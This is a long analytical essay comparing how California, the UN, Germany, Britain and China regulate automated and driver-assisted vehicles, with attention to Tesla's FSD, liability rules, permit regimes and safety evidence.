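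Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who had criticised Uber in 2016, argued in Robohub's *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2022) that Tesla's system should fall under the state's permit rules. He reasoned that the legislature wrote rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver, and that those rules would apply to nothing if a supervising human made a car non-autonomous. He concluded that a developing system must count as capable of driving even though it can't yet do so safely, much as some children can drive a car but shouldn't.

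Smith then distinguishes what a developer thinks its system can do now (the functional level) from what it hopes the system will eventually do (the aspirational level). He agrees with Tesla that FSD is functionally driver assistance. But Tesla gave it a name that expressed a more ambitious goal, and in 2022 was releasing it as a "beta" to selected customers with a warning that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". California's law allows test drivers to be employees, contractors or anyone else the manufacturer designates, and in Smith's view Tesla had designated these customers.

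The permit argument is hard to answer and fully refutes Uber's claim. The customer argument is weaker. Smith himself had pointed out in 2016 that Uber's cars were on the road to develop the technology, whereas Tesla's were there mainly to take their owners somewhere. Applying the testing rules to those owners would also have been awkward, because California requires test drivers to have training, at least three years' driving experience and an almost clean licence, and Tesla would have had to check this for every customer. In practice, the rules would have ended the public beta or forced Tesla to run it with its own staff, which Smith might well consider the right result.

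In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether FSD fell outside the rules, citing software updates, videos of dangerous driving and federal investigations. Three and a half years later, Tesla was using FSD, still as a Level 2 system, to carry paying passengers in California.

### Tesla's passenger service

Tesla opened this service in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025 under a charter permit, the kind limousine companies hold. Pat Tsen, a senior official at the CPUC, said in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Tsen compared the service to an Uber driver switching on FSD during a ride. Unlike Tesla, Waymo has to tell the commission where each trip went, how far its cars drove and when one was stuck for more than two minutes.

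That October, Tesla (2025) argued to the commission that it would make no sense to restrict Level 2 systems only when a licensed carrier uses them. A driver using Level 2 remains responsible at all times, so the car is no more autonomous in law than one without the system. More than a dozen other makers sell such systems, and private motorists and ride-hailing drivers may use them anywhere in the country without a permit. Tesla also said that it trains and audits its drivers, and that FSD shuts off for the rest of the drive if the driver doesn't show enough attention.

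Tesla also said it had completed more than 40,000 rides in California, nearly all with FSD on for at least part of the way, and had reported three incidents to the federal government. In one, a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path, and in the other two, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind. If the rides averaged eight miles, they came to about 320,000 miles. Human drivers would have about 0.6 reported crashes over that distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. That is too little driving to show whether the service is safer or more dangerous than an ordinary taxi.

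Tesla's larger figure is one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with one per 702,000 miles for American drivers in general. The comparison makes Tesla look safer than it should, because people use Autopilot heavily on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and because Tesla counts only the more serious crashes. The figure also measures the software and the driver together, so even if it were exactly right, a regulator could not use it to predict how the software would perform alone.

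San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 gave Tesla a better argument for keeping a driver in the car. Waymo's stalled cars overwhelmed its remote staff with requests for help, while Tesla (2026) told the commission that its own cars had completed every ride that day. A driver can easily deal with a problem that is obvious and leaves time to react, but the problem in Uber's Tempe crash was neither obvious nor slow to develop.

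In the same filing, Tesla opposed two Waymo proposals. The first would have required carriers to get a passenger's consent before each Level 2 ride. Tesla said it already tells passengers when they sign up, and that under SAE's definitions the driver decides when to use the system. The second would have banned carriers from calling a Level 2 service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla replied that existing advertising law was enough.

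Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, objected that Tesla wanted the legal protection of a supervised system and the marketing benefits of an autonomous one. It also noted that a California judge had ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" broke the state's false advertising laws. So Tesla is right that those laws cover the problem, but the ruling came more than three years after the DMV brought the case, and by then Tesla had sold the software under those names to many people.

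Uber, now a ride-hailing platform that no longer develops its own self-driving cars, also took part in this proceeding. It asked for rules that "clearly" distinguish driver assistance, and Tesla opposed the proposal.

The commission put Level 2 on its agenda when it opened the proceeding, as CPUC (2025) announced in August 2025. Baker's draft decision of September 2026 did not address Level 2.

Tesla takes a different position elsewhere. In its February filing, it calls its service in Austin, Texas, "autonomous". In August 2026 Nevada authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles during its first year in the county that includes Las Vegas, five times Waymo's limit, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

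A company can honestly run a supervised service in one state and a driverless one in another, so this is not necessarily evasion. But if Tesla applies for a driverless permit in California, officials will have none of the trip and stoppage records that a permitted service would have had to provide. The state's new minimum of 50,000 test miles counts only driving under a testing permit, so Tesla would start with almost no qualifying miles. However, fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in ten days, so the minimum gives a large company little reason to enter the permit system early.

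### The 2026 definition

The California DMV's April 2026 rules changed the definition of an autonomous vehicle in ways that largely follow Smith's argument. Under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the term covers a vehicle that is "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. A car still counts as an autonomous test vehicle if a person monitors it and takes over when needed, so the text alone would be enough to reject Uber's 2016 defence.

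The DMV also adopted the 2021 edition of the SAE levels. Smith had pointed out that the edition in the old rules lacked a useful statement, found in later editions, that a maker may not classify an automated driving feature as driver assistance merely because testing it on the road requires a supervising driver.

The California DMV lists media sources among the evidence it may use to classify a system, so a video of a chief executive promising that customers' cars will soon drive themselves could presumably count as evidence.

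It is less certain that the new wording covers FSD. Tesla can say that it designed the current version as driver assistance and that a future product is a separate matter. It can also argue that the regulation can't go further than the statute, which refers to a system's capabilities and not its maker's goals. The definition also allows the DMV to examine a company's classification but doesn't require it to. Reclassifying FSD would affect a product that thousands of Californians use every day, which makes it much harder than revoking the registrations of 16 Volvos. Collingridge's dilemma applies here, since the state could have settled the question more easily before Tesla released the software widely.

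### Federal investigations

NHTSA can order the recall of a defective vehicle at any level of automation, so calling a system Level 2 does not protect it from one. EVXL reported on two of NHTSA's investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

One investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD is supposed to detect when sun glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA found nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which it failed to do so. Tesla changed the software, but NHTSA concluded that the update would have made a difference in only three of the nine. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it can order a recall. The other investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles and more than 50 traffic violations, including running red lights.

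The visibility case shows how much a driver's supervision depends on the car. A driver who relies on the car to warn when it can't see well enough may not notice in time that it has failed to do so. The case also shows how slow defect law can be. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and took seventeen months to reach the engineering stage, while California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise. NHTSA also thought that limits in Tesla's internal data might have led to under-reporting of similar crashes. The agency had the power to act on a supervised system but depended on the maker for much of its evidence, as California had with Cruise.

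### UN Regulation No. 171

The United Nations forum took another approach to supervised systems, adopting Regulation No. 171 in March 2024, almost four years after its rule for Level 3. Until then, makers in Europe got approval for such systems mainly under an older steering regulation, which covered functions one at a time, such as keeping in lane or changing lanes when the driver signals. It did not suit systems that combine these functions and choose their own manoeuvres. Some makers needed exemptions to sell cars that let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

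No. 171 treats the driver's attention as part of the system's design:

- The car must check that the driver is engaged, by monitoring the hands, the eyes or both. It must warn a driver who looks away for more than a few seconds.
- If the driver ignores the warnings, they grow stronger, and the car eventually brings itself to a stop. A driver who keeps ignoring them loses the use of the system for the rest of the trip.
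- The maker must not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do.
- After sale, the maker must monitor the system and report safety-critical events to the approval authority.

Tesla has had to rename FSD in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla now sells it there as "Tesla Assisted Driving", while American customers still buy "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

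The forum probably addressed Level 3 before Level 2 because Level 3 let the driver stop watching, which raised a new legal question, while Level 2 looked like an improvement on existing equipment. That order was reasonable in 2019, but it left the most widely used form of automation with the least suitable rule. Makers also had good commercial reasons to stay at Level 2 or, like BMW and Mercedes, to return to it.

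The choice of level matters less under UN Regulation No. 171, because a maker that chooses Level 2 still has substantial duties to monitor the driver and report what goes wrong. In California, the same choice removes nearly all of the state's special duties.

### Where else the line could go

A regulator could classify systems by what their makers intend, by what they can do or by the human's role. Two of these criteria can be interpreted in more than one way, and the interpretation determines whether the stricter rules apply to Uber and Tesla.

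| What decides the classification | Uber's cars in 2016 | Tesla's FSD | How a company might avoid the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's long-term goal | Inside | Inside | Announce a more modest goal |
| How safely the system drives alone | Outside | Outside, until some unknown date | Say that it still needs supervision |
| How much of the driving it attempts | Inside | Inside | Remove a function, such as stopping at traffic lights |
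| The role the maker assigns to the human | Outside | Outside | Put a driver in the seat |
| Why the human is there | Inside | Inside for paid drivers, doubtful for owners | Let customers do the testing |

A test based on a company's long-term goal would cover both Uber, which said it was building robotaxis, and Tesla, which put its ambition in its product's name. But a company can change what it says more easily than what it builds. It could develop a driverless system while selling the supervised version under a modest name, without promising autonomy, and officials would need its internal documents to connect the two. The test would also be stricter on a crude lane-keeping aid whose maker hopes to build robotaxis than on an excellent city-driving system whose maker doesn't.

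If regulation covers only systems that can drive safely alone, bad prototypes escape it. Uber's 2016 cars would have been exempt because they could not drive safely without human help, which was the reason to regulate them. Tesla's FSD would be covered at some point as it improved, but SAE doubts that any practical set of tests could establish a system's level of automation, and a software update might change the classification overnight.

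A supervised system does not become steadily safer as its software improves, because drivers pay less attention when they rarely have to intervene. If a car needs its driver to intervene once every 10 miles, a driver going 30 mph intervenes every 20 minutes and stays alert. If the car improves until it needs help only once every 5,000 miles, someone who drives an hour a day at the same speed will go more than five months between interventions, and may well be looking at a phone when the next one is needed. The improved car may still be safer overall, even though its driver is a much worse safeguard.

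The amount of driving a system attempts is easier to check, because an official could establish it from the owner's manual and an afternoon's drive. Lane centring keeps a car in its lane and leaves traffic lights, junctions and pedestrians to the driver. Uber's Volvos attempted to handle all of these, and so does FSD. This criterion is also close to what Smith means by a capability that is not yet safe. But it would include other makers' city-driving systems and their ordinary customers, for whom a permit requiring trained and vetted test drivers makes little sense.

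If regulators go by how the maker describes the human's role, the rules cover neither company. Uber made this argument about its own cars in 2016. Asking why the human is there gives a better answer. Uber paid employees to supervise its cars while they carried passengers in San Francisco. Tesla now pays trained drivers to do the same in that city, and a bystander would struggle to tell the two arrangements apart. The main difference is that Tesla also sells its software to the public. A self-employed Uber driver who switches on FSD in a private car falls somewhere between Tesla's paid drivers and its ordinary customers.

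Of these tests, the amount of driving a system attempts comes closest to closing the gap, because neither company could have avoided it by adding a driver or making more modest claims. A regulator could require crash and stoppage reports for every system that attempts the whole driving task, which would also address Tesla's complaint about unequal treatment. It could reserve permits for companies that pay people to supervise such systems. But neither duty would have made the operator in Tempe watch the road. That requires a rule about attention like the one in No. 171, and it should cover professional test drivers as well as customers.

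## Germany and Britain: driverless law before driverless vehicles

Germany's law on driverless vehicles took effect in July 2021 and Britain's received royal assent in May 2024, but by autumn 2026 neither country had a regular driverless taxi service. California wrote its rules when test cars were already on its streets, whereas German and British legislators had to imagine much of what they were regulating. A large part of their work was deciding who is responsible for a crash or a traffic offence when nobody is driving.

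### Germany's 2017 law

Germany regulated the levels of automation in order. In June 2017 it changed its Road Traffic Act to allow cars that drive themselves with a driver on board, which covers Level 3. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road but must stay alert enough to notice a request to take over. They must also take over without a request if the system obviously can no longer handle the driving, for example after a tyre bursts. The car records when and where control switches between the driver and the system, so that a court can establish which was driving.

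Legislators mostly kept the existing rule on compensation. In Germany the keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable for injuries the car causes even if nobody was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers the damages. The 2017 law doubled the ceilings on this strict liability for cars in automated mode, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage.

For more than four years no car on sale could use the law, because makers still needed type approval and the UN forum did not adopt a technical rule for Level 3 until 2020. The law required the transport ministry to evaluate it after the end of 2019. The resulting federal government report, the Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), is dated 14 April 2021, eight months before Germany approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot. By then the driverless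 bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), had been in parliament for five weeks. As with the UN speed limit, officials started on the next stage before any customer had driven a car under the first rule.

### The 2021 law and its technical supervisor

The aim this time was to move from trials to regular driverless operation, according to the German parliament's transport committee in its report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021). The law lets Level 4 vehicles drive with nobody on board in operating areas approved by a public authority.

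Each vehicle still needs a technical supervisor, a person elsewhere who can switch it off and can approve manoeuvres that it proposes. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line:

1. The vehicle may not break traffic law on its own initiative, so it stops safely.
2. It proposes to cross the line and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge whether that is sensible.
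3. If the supervisor agrees, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.
4. If the manoeuvre would endanger somebody, the vehicle must refuse it even though the supervisor has agreed.

The supervisor therefore never steers and does not have to watch constantly. The law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. Someone who looks after 30 vehicles and needs a minute for each decision can easily handle the occasional blocked lane, but if a power cut stops all 30 at once, the last vehicle waits half an hour.

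Other parts of the law reflect what people worried about at the time. When a vehicle cannot avoid doing harm, the law requires it to put human life first and forbids it to choose between people by personal characteristics such as age or sex, as an ethics commission had recommended in 2017. The principle is good, but it would not have helped in the Cruise crash, which involved no such choice.

The law also splits permission between several authorities. Kizilirmak (2026), in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, lists what a robotaxi company has to obtain:

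- an operating permit for the vehicle, which comes from the federal motor transport authority, the KBA;
- approval of the operating area, which comes from the authority responsible in that state;
- registration of each vehicle for road use;
- a licence under passenger transport law, if it wants to carry paying customers.

The KBA can separately allow testing that goes beyond these limits, according to the Bundestag's research service.

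Germany approves a vehicle separately from the area where it will operate, which is close to what London and Danks proposed. An expansion like the one California granted Waymo in a single approval could involve several German state authorities, and they may not have staff who can assess it. A paper in the Bundestag's records argues that only the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can decide whether a foreign vehicle permit is equivalent to a German one, because the state authorities lack the expertise.

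### How many vehicles followed

Germany's first commercial use of driverless technology after the law took effect was a parking system at Stuttgart airport. The KBA approved the system, from Bosch and Mercedes, in November 2022. It lets empty cars park themselves in one garage.

Passenger services have mostly stayed at the trial stage. Kizilirmak found no regular service in Germany in September 2026 comparable to those in the United States and China, where companies ran more than 8,000 robotaxis in over 20 cities. The KBA was still issuing test permits, including one in July 2026 that lets the Chinese developer Momenta test Level 4 vehicles nationwide. AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* reported that in June the association of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies used a research vehicle in Berlin to simulate the kind of drive an inspector would use to approve an operating area. This approval is one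 of the main checks in the law, which was almost five years old by then. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* said such passenger services could start in 2028. Waymo plans to open in Munich towards the end of 2027.

Green members of the Bundestag called the 2021 law the world's first for vehicles up to Level 4, in a question that the Bundesregierung answered in *Modellregionen autonomes und vernetztes Fahren* (2026). Members of the far-right AfD complained that they saw no German lead in deploying the technology, and the government replied in *Forschungs-, Technologie- und Transferstand beim autonomen Fahren in Deutschland* (2026).

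Kizilirmak considers the slow start an understandable result of a scheme that puts testing and proof of safety before growth. That may be part of the reason, but the limited supply of vehicles probably mattered more. Christoph Stiller, who researches self-driving cars at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, told Knauth (2026, *Autofahren der Zukunft*) that Germany was very strong at Level 3 but that Level 4 worried him, because only a few American and Chinese companies offered it. Waymo announced its first German tests five years after the law allowed driverless services. The prospect of needing four separate permissions probably discouraged it, but it also had plenty of American cities to expand into.

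### The European Union's limit of 1,500

German legislators meant their technical rules to be temporary. According to the reasons given in a Bundestag paper for the 2022 ordinance that implements the law, European type approval assumed that every vehicle had a driver, so Germany wrote national rules to apply until the European Union harmonised its own.

A few weeks after that ordinance, the European Union adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 of August 2022, which created a type approval for driverless systems in three uses: vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must describe the operating conditions, submit to an audit of its safety management and report problems after sale. An approval is valid throughout the Union, but each country still decides where the vehicles may run.

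A maker may sell only a small series under this approval, which for passenger cars is up to 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would lift the limit, starting with automated parking, but the Bundestag's research service still described the general limit as current in 2026. The new UN rules could eventually provide another way to approve driverless vehicles in larger numbers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) asked member states to vote for the rules, partly because they would bring economies of scale.

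The Commission justified the limit partly by saying that few driverless vehicles would be available at first. This is a weak reason, because a limit only has an effect once there are many vehicles, and by then the reason no longer applies. It also provides no test for when to raise the limit.

A quota of 1,500 is not especially tight, though. Suppose a maker sells 1,500 robotaxis of one type at the start of each year and each covers 60,000 kilometres annually. In under three years, the fleet would pass 275 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock give for comparing death rates. A regulator could learn a lot from that much driving. A company that wanted a fleet as large as the nearly 4,000 cars Waymo recalled in 2026 would need almost three years to build it. That delay would hurt the business, but it would not amount to a ban.

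### The Law Commissions' review

Britain prepared more slowly. In 2018 it passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, which makes the insurer pay when a car causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person doesn't have to prove who was at fault, and the insurer can recover the money from the party responsible. The Act applies only to vehicles on a government list.

In the same year, ministers asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, independent bodies that review the law, to work out what else would have to change. After three rounds of consultation, the commissions published 75 recommendations in January 2022. They wanted the law to draw a sharp line based on whether a person has to monitor the driving. If so, the car only assists and that person is the driver. If not, the car drives itself, and the law should stop treating the person in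 the front seat as its driver.

This deals with much of the difficulty Mark Fagan saw in Level 3. Parliament adopted most of the commissions' scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously in stated places or circumstances and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that the equipment controls the vehicle and no person is monitoring it in order to step in immediately. The test combines the maker's intention, the vehicle's ability and the human's role. Whether Uber's cars in San Francisco counted as autonomous depended on which of these three criteria was used. Both a crude prototype and a polished system that needs supervision would fail the British test.

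A company has more reason to accept the higher classification in Britain than in California. It takes on duties, but its customers are no longer responsible for how the car drives, which is a selling point.

The Act requires ministers to set out what counts as safe in a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If such drivers did a tenth of the driving and caused half of the crashes, the others would crash 44% less often per mile than the average, and a car would need to be at least that much safer than average to qualify. The cars that Kalra and Groves wanted to admit early, at 10% safer than average, would not meet that standard.

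The Act gives responsibility to three kinds of people and companies:

- The authorised self-driving entity is the company, usually the maker or the software developer, that answers for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine it, order it to fix faults, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.
- The user-in-charge is a person in the driver's seat of a car that may hand control back. While the car drives itself, this person has immunity from offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding or running a red light. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.
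- Where the vehicle needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey and deals with breakdowns or obstructions.

If a car driving itself hits a motorcyclist once the Act is fully in force, the insurer pays the motorcyclist and may then claim against the maker. The person in the driver's seat has committed no driving offence, and the regulator pursues the authorised entity. If the car had asked the person to take over and the time allowed had run out before the crash, the person would be responsible as an ordinary driver. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a similar shift of liability for AI agents.

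Parliament also made it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with a heavier penalty when the concealed fault leads to death or serious injury. Under such a law, Cruise could have faced prosecution as well as a suspended permit for failing to mention that its car had dragged a woman. The Act also gives police powers to stop and seize automated vehicles, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, and it provides for investigations of incidents.

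### What is in force in Britain

Much of this has yet to be put into practice. The government brought commercial pilots forward by a year, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the whole Act to come into force from late 2027.

| Provision | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurer's duty to pay (2018 Act) | In force, for vehicles on the government's list |
| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
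| Statement of Safety Principles | A proposal |
| Authorisation of vehicles and companies | Expected from late 2027 |
| Immunity for users-in-charge | Expected from late 2027 |
| Licences for operators of vehicles with no user-in-charge | Expected from late 2027 |

Officials have filled the gap by using the 2018 list to assess vehicles for the pilots. A national agency issues the passenger permits, which can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for only about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology law. An expiry date is sensible in a pilot because somebody has to decide whether to continue, a decision Parliament avoided for three decades with road locomotives.

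London's transport authority, TfL, must consent before a company can get a permit for the capital. San Francisco had no such veto in 2023. But the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) points out that consent gives TfL only one chance to influence a permit, and that TfL has given no date for publishing its criteria. According to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), the committee of elected London politicians also wants TfL to issue and withdraw permits itself and to set fleet limits once the full rules take effect. Those limits would allow the gradual growth that San Francisco asked for.

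On 3 September 2026 Uber and the British developer Wayve began selling the first rides in London marketed as autonomous, without using the new permit. TfL licenses the cars as private hire vehicles, the same category as minicabs. Each car has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey. According to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026), no operator in London had yet completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process.

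The arrangement resembles Tesla's in California. Because a person supervises the car, the new rules on responsibility do not apply, and a driver who fails to catch the software's mistake could be prosecuted. Uber and Wayve are complying with the law and may well want a driver in the car while the software improves. But Britain spent years preparing to move responsibility from drivers to companies, and the first commercial service leaves it with the driver.

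### Settled liability and unsettled detail

The best argument for legislating early is that some questions don't depend on how the technology develops. An injured cyclist needs compensation whether the car used lidar or cameras, and a passenger should not be prosecuted when software runs a red light. Germany has kept its strict liability for vehicle keepers through both reforms, and Britain built its 2024 Act on the 2018 insurance rule without having to replace it. Insurers and companies can plan around rules like these before they know which vehicles will succeed.

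Germany's operating rules have needed more work. The VDA (2021), the German carmakers' association, warned that the draft law did not explicitly cover private cars, although the ministry meant to include them. The drafters had shuttles in mind, and they required frequent inspections and a technically qualified supervisor, which a bus company can arrange but a family can't. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry's association, Bitkom, still asked for changes that would make Level 4 realistic in private cars, and it objected to duplicate checks and unclear responsibilities. The paper spends ten pages on changes to the 2022 ordinance before it reaches the law itself, which suggests that the most detailed rules have caused the most trouble. Both associations represent companies that want fewer obligations, but the VDA's complaint about private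 cars was specific and came before the law passed.

The German government has also had to add rules. Under German law, the technical supervisor may approve a manoeuvre but not drive the vehicle remotely, so companies that wanted remote drivers needed a separate ordinance. *Bericht aus Deutschland* (Ortgiese, 2025) lists this ordinance among the country's legal bases for automated driving. A 2026 bill would amend the Road Traffic Act again, and the KBA (2026) commented on automated driving, among other subjects.

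In Collingridge's terms, these mistakes were easy to correct, because legislators only had to change an ordinance or add another, and hardly any vehicles were on the road to be disrupted. The greater risk was that a badly fitting rule would keep vehicles off the road, so nobody would discover the problem. This may have happened with private cars in Germany, though few families would have bought a Level 4 car anyway at the prices makers charged for Level 3.

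Britain mostly avoided premature detail by leaving it to later regulations. Parliament settled who would be responsible but deferred the harder question of how to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough. More than two years after royal assent, the Statement of Safety Principles was still only a proposal, according to the road safety body PACTS. Developers therefore knew that their cars must match a careful and competent driver, but not how the government would judge that.

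### Readiness for the first driverless services

Germany and Britain both pass the readiness test on timing, Germany by several years. Their results are weaker evidence than California's, because a country can always have its rules ready first by keeping the vehicles out.

Germany does fairly well on data and powers. The keeper of a driverless vehicle has to store records of its position, use of the system and the supervisor's interventions, and the KBA can demand them. The state authorities' skill is more doubtful, since they have approved so few operating areas. Britain's Act provides stronger powers, especially over companies that conceal safety information, but its full authorisation scheme will not exist until 2027. Britain's pilot guidance does at least cover first responders, according to Wong's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance*.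 California wrote most of its duties towards first responders after its fire crews had complained.

Because London waited, the Assembly committee could also take evidence from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned the operators' safety claims. The committee doubted that results from American cities would hold in London. It was right to ask for local evidence, but that evidence can only come from driving in London, and the timetable leaves little time to gather it. One stated purpose of the pilots is to find out which commercial models work, but a 12-month permit that started in January 2027 would end in January 2028, after the full rules are due. Ministers could use early results or amend the rules later, but they will probably have to write the first version before any pilot has finished.

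Neither country has faced a serious failure of a driverless taxi, so the third test remains open. In Germany the KBA can withdraw a vehicle's permit and a state can withdraw approval for an area, so they could respond partially, as California did when it banned Waymo from freeways. But Germany has no independent investigator for road crashes, as it has for aircraft and trains, and would depend on police, prosecutors and the company's records. Britain's Act provides for inspectors who investigate automated vehicle incidents to find causes, not to assign blame. That part of the scheme is due after the pilots begin, so a driverless taxi could crash before any inspectors are in place.

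## China: local trials, speed-capped permits and a national standard

China let driverless taxis start under permits from city and district governments, whereas Germany and Britain wrote national laws before the taxis arrived. In August 2022 the internet company Baidu began charging for rides in Wuhan in cars with no driver on board. By mid-2026 its service, Apollo Go, had driven more than 240 million kilometres without a driver, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). China's first national safety standard that binds the makers of such cars takes effect on 1 July 2027.

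### City and district permits

A Chinese carmaker normally needs approval from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before it can sell a model. Trials avoid this requirement, because the police can give a test car temporary plates. The central government set a common framework for trials in 2021, and cities fill in the details. Xiamen's draft rules, 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), set out the usual stages. A company first tests the car on the road, then carries people or goods as a trial ("demonstration application"), and finally as a service ("demonstration operation").

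Shenzhen went further in August 2022 with China's first local law on automated vehicles, which covers topics from testing to registration and liability. The city can now register Level 3 and Level 4 cars listed in its own product catalogue for use within Shenzhen. This information comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of AI models.

Some of the most detailed rules come from districts. Pingshan, in Shenzhen, has set these steps towards a paid driverless service since May 2026:

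1. Cars of the same configuration must cover at least 15,000 km of road tests in the district before one of them runs with an empty driver's seat. Up to five cars may pool their distance.
2. The company must complete at least 8,000 km of driverless tests before it carries people or goods without a driver.
3. Each car must then complete 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless trial service before the company can charge for rides.

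Five cars each driving 200 km a day could finish the first step in 15 days. Based on the American crash rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, a car that crashed a hundred times as often would still have a 17% chance of covering 15,000 km without a crash. Like California's minimum, the distance can expose common faults but provides little evidence about rare ones.

Other places set different requirements. Jiangmen, also in Guangdong province, requires a company to complete 200,000 km of road tests and 100,000 km of trial service, and to have carried 10,000 passengers, before it charges for driverless rides. Xinjiang requires 1,000 km or 240 hours of testing for a car with a safety officer on board, but 5,000 km for one with a remote officer. Tianjin has proposed judging companies partly by how often a person has to make a critical intervention. California has just dropped a similar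 measure, which was misleading because it counted routine takeovers. Tianjin's would exclude them.

Many of these rules accept experience from other cities but still require some local driving, which is a less demanding version of what London and Danks recommended. Local driving matters because a car that handles Shenzhen's wide avenues well may struggle on Chongqing's steep, twisting roads.

Shanghai's rules of October 2026 deal more directly with what happens when a car fails. A company running tests or trial services without a safety officer on board must have one remote officer per car, or one for every three cars if the city agrees. It must send somebody within 15 minutes if a car cannot continue. After a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag, the company must suspend the test or service at once, report within 24 hours and send an analysis within five days.

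But in January the three city departments that issued these rules also published a plan, *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2026), to carry more than six million passengers in Level 4 vehicles and open 2,000 square kilometres to automated driving by 2027. Officials who have to meet these targets have a reason to be lenient when they review crash reports.

Under the new rules, a vehicle in full commercial service in Shanghai must be in the national ministry's catalogue, so a company cannot reach that stage through city trials alone.

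### The first Level 3 permits

The national route opened in November 2023, when four ministries invited applications for a pilot of production-ready cars at Levels 3 and 4. According to *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2023), a law firm's guide to the notice, each carmaker had to apply together with a company that would use the cars. A safety officer had to sit in the driver's seat whenever a car was on the road.

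Twenty-nine partnerships applied, the ministries chose nine, and two of those passed. 环球网's *首批L3级自动驾驶获批,意味着什么?* (2025), which carries a state television report, says that assessors reviewed the makers' development and emergency procedures and had outside laboratories test the cars. They also checked whether the host city could manage the pilot and respond to emergencies.

The industry ministry announced both permits on 15 December 2025:

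| | Changan Deepal SL03 | Arcfox Alpha S |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed in automated mode | 50 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Conditions | One lane of a motorway or urban expressway, in congested traffic | One lane of a motorway or urban expressway |
| City | Chongqing | Beijing |
| Roads | Parts of the Inner Ring Expressway, the New Inner Ring Expressway and Yudu Avenue | Parts of the Jingtai, Airport North Line and Daxing Airport expressways |
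| Permitted user | Chongqing Changan Chelian Technology | Beijing Chuxing Automobile Service |

The road sections come from ChinaEVHome's *China's First L3 Autonomous Driving Models Gain Market Approval* (2025), and the names of the users from the financial news site 鉅亨網. Private buyers could not get either car, but the public could hail one as a taxi. Beijing issued its first Level 3 number plates to three Arcfox cars on 23 December, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025).

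The ministry set speed caps for each product, whereas the United Nations put its 60 km/h cap in the regulation itself and needed two and a half years to draft, adopt and bring into force a higher one. China can in principle raise one product's cap when the evidence justifies it, without changing the rules for others. But makers cannot easily tell what they would have to show to get a higher cap. Liu Fawang, an official at one of the ministry's centres, told state television only that the limits might gradually loosen as the pilot went on and the industry understood the risks better.

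Unnamed experts in China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) call the pilot a controlled experiment to collect real-world data. The pilot can show how the software handles traffic in Chongqing and Beijing, but it is less suited to showing how ordinary owners respond to takeover requests, because a safety officer is at work and knows the car is being tested.

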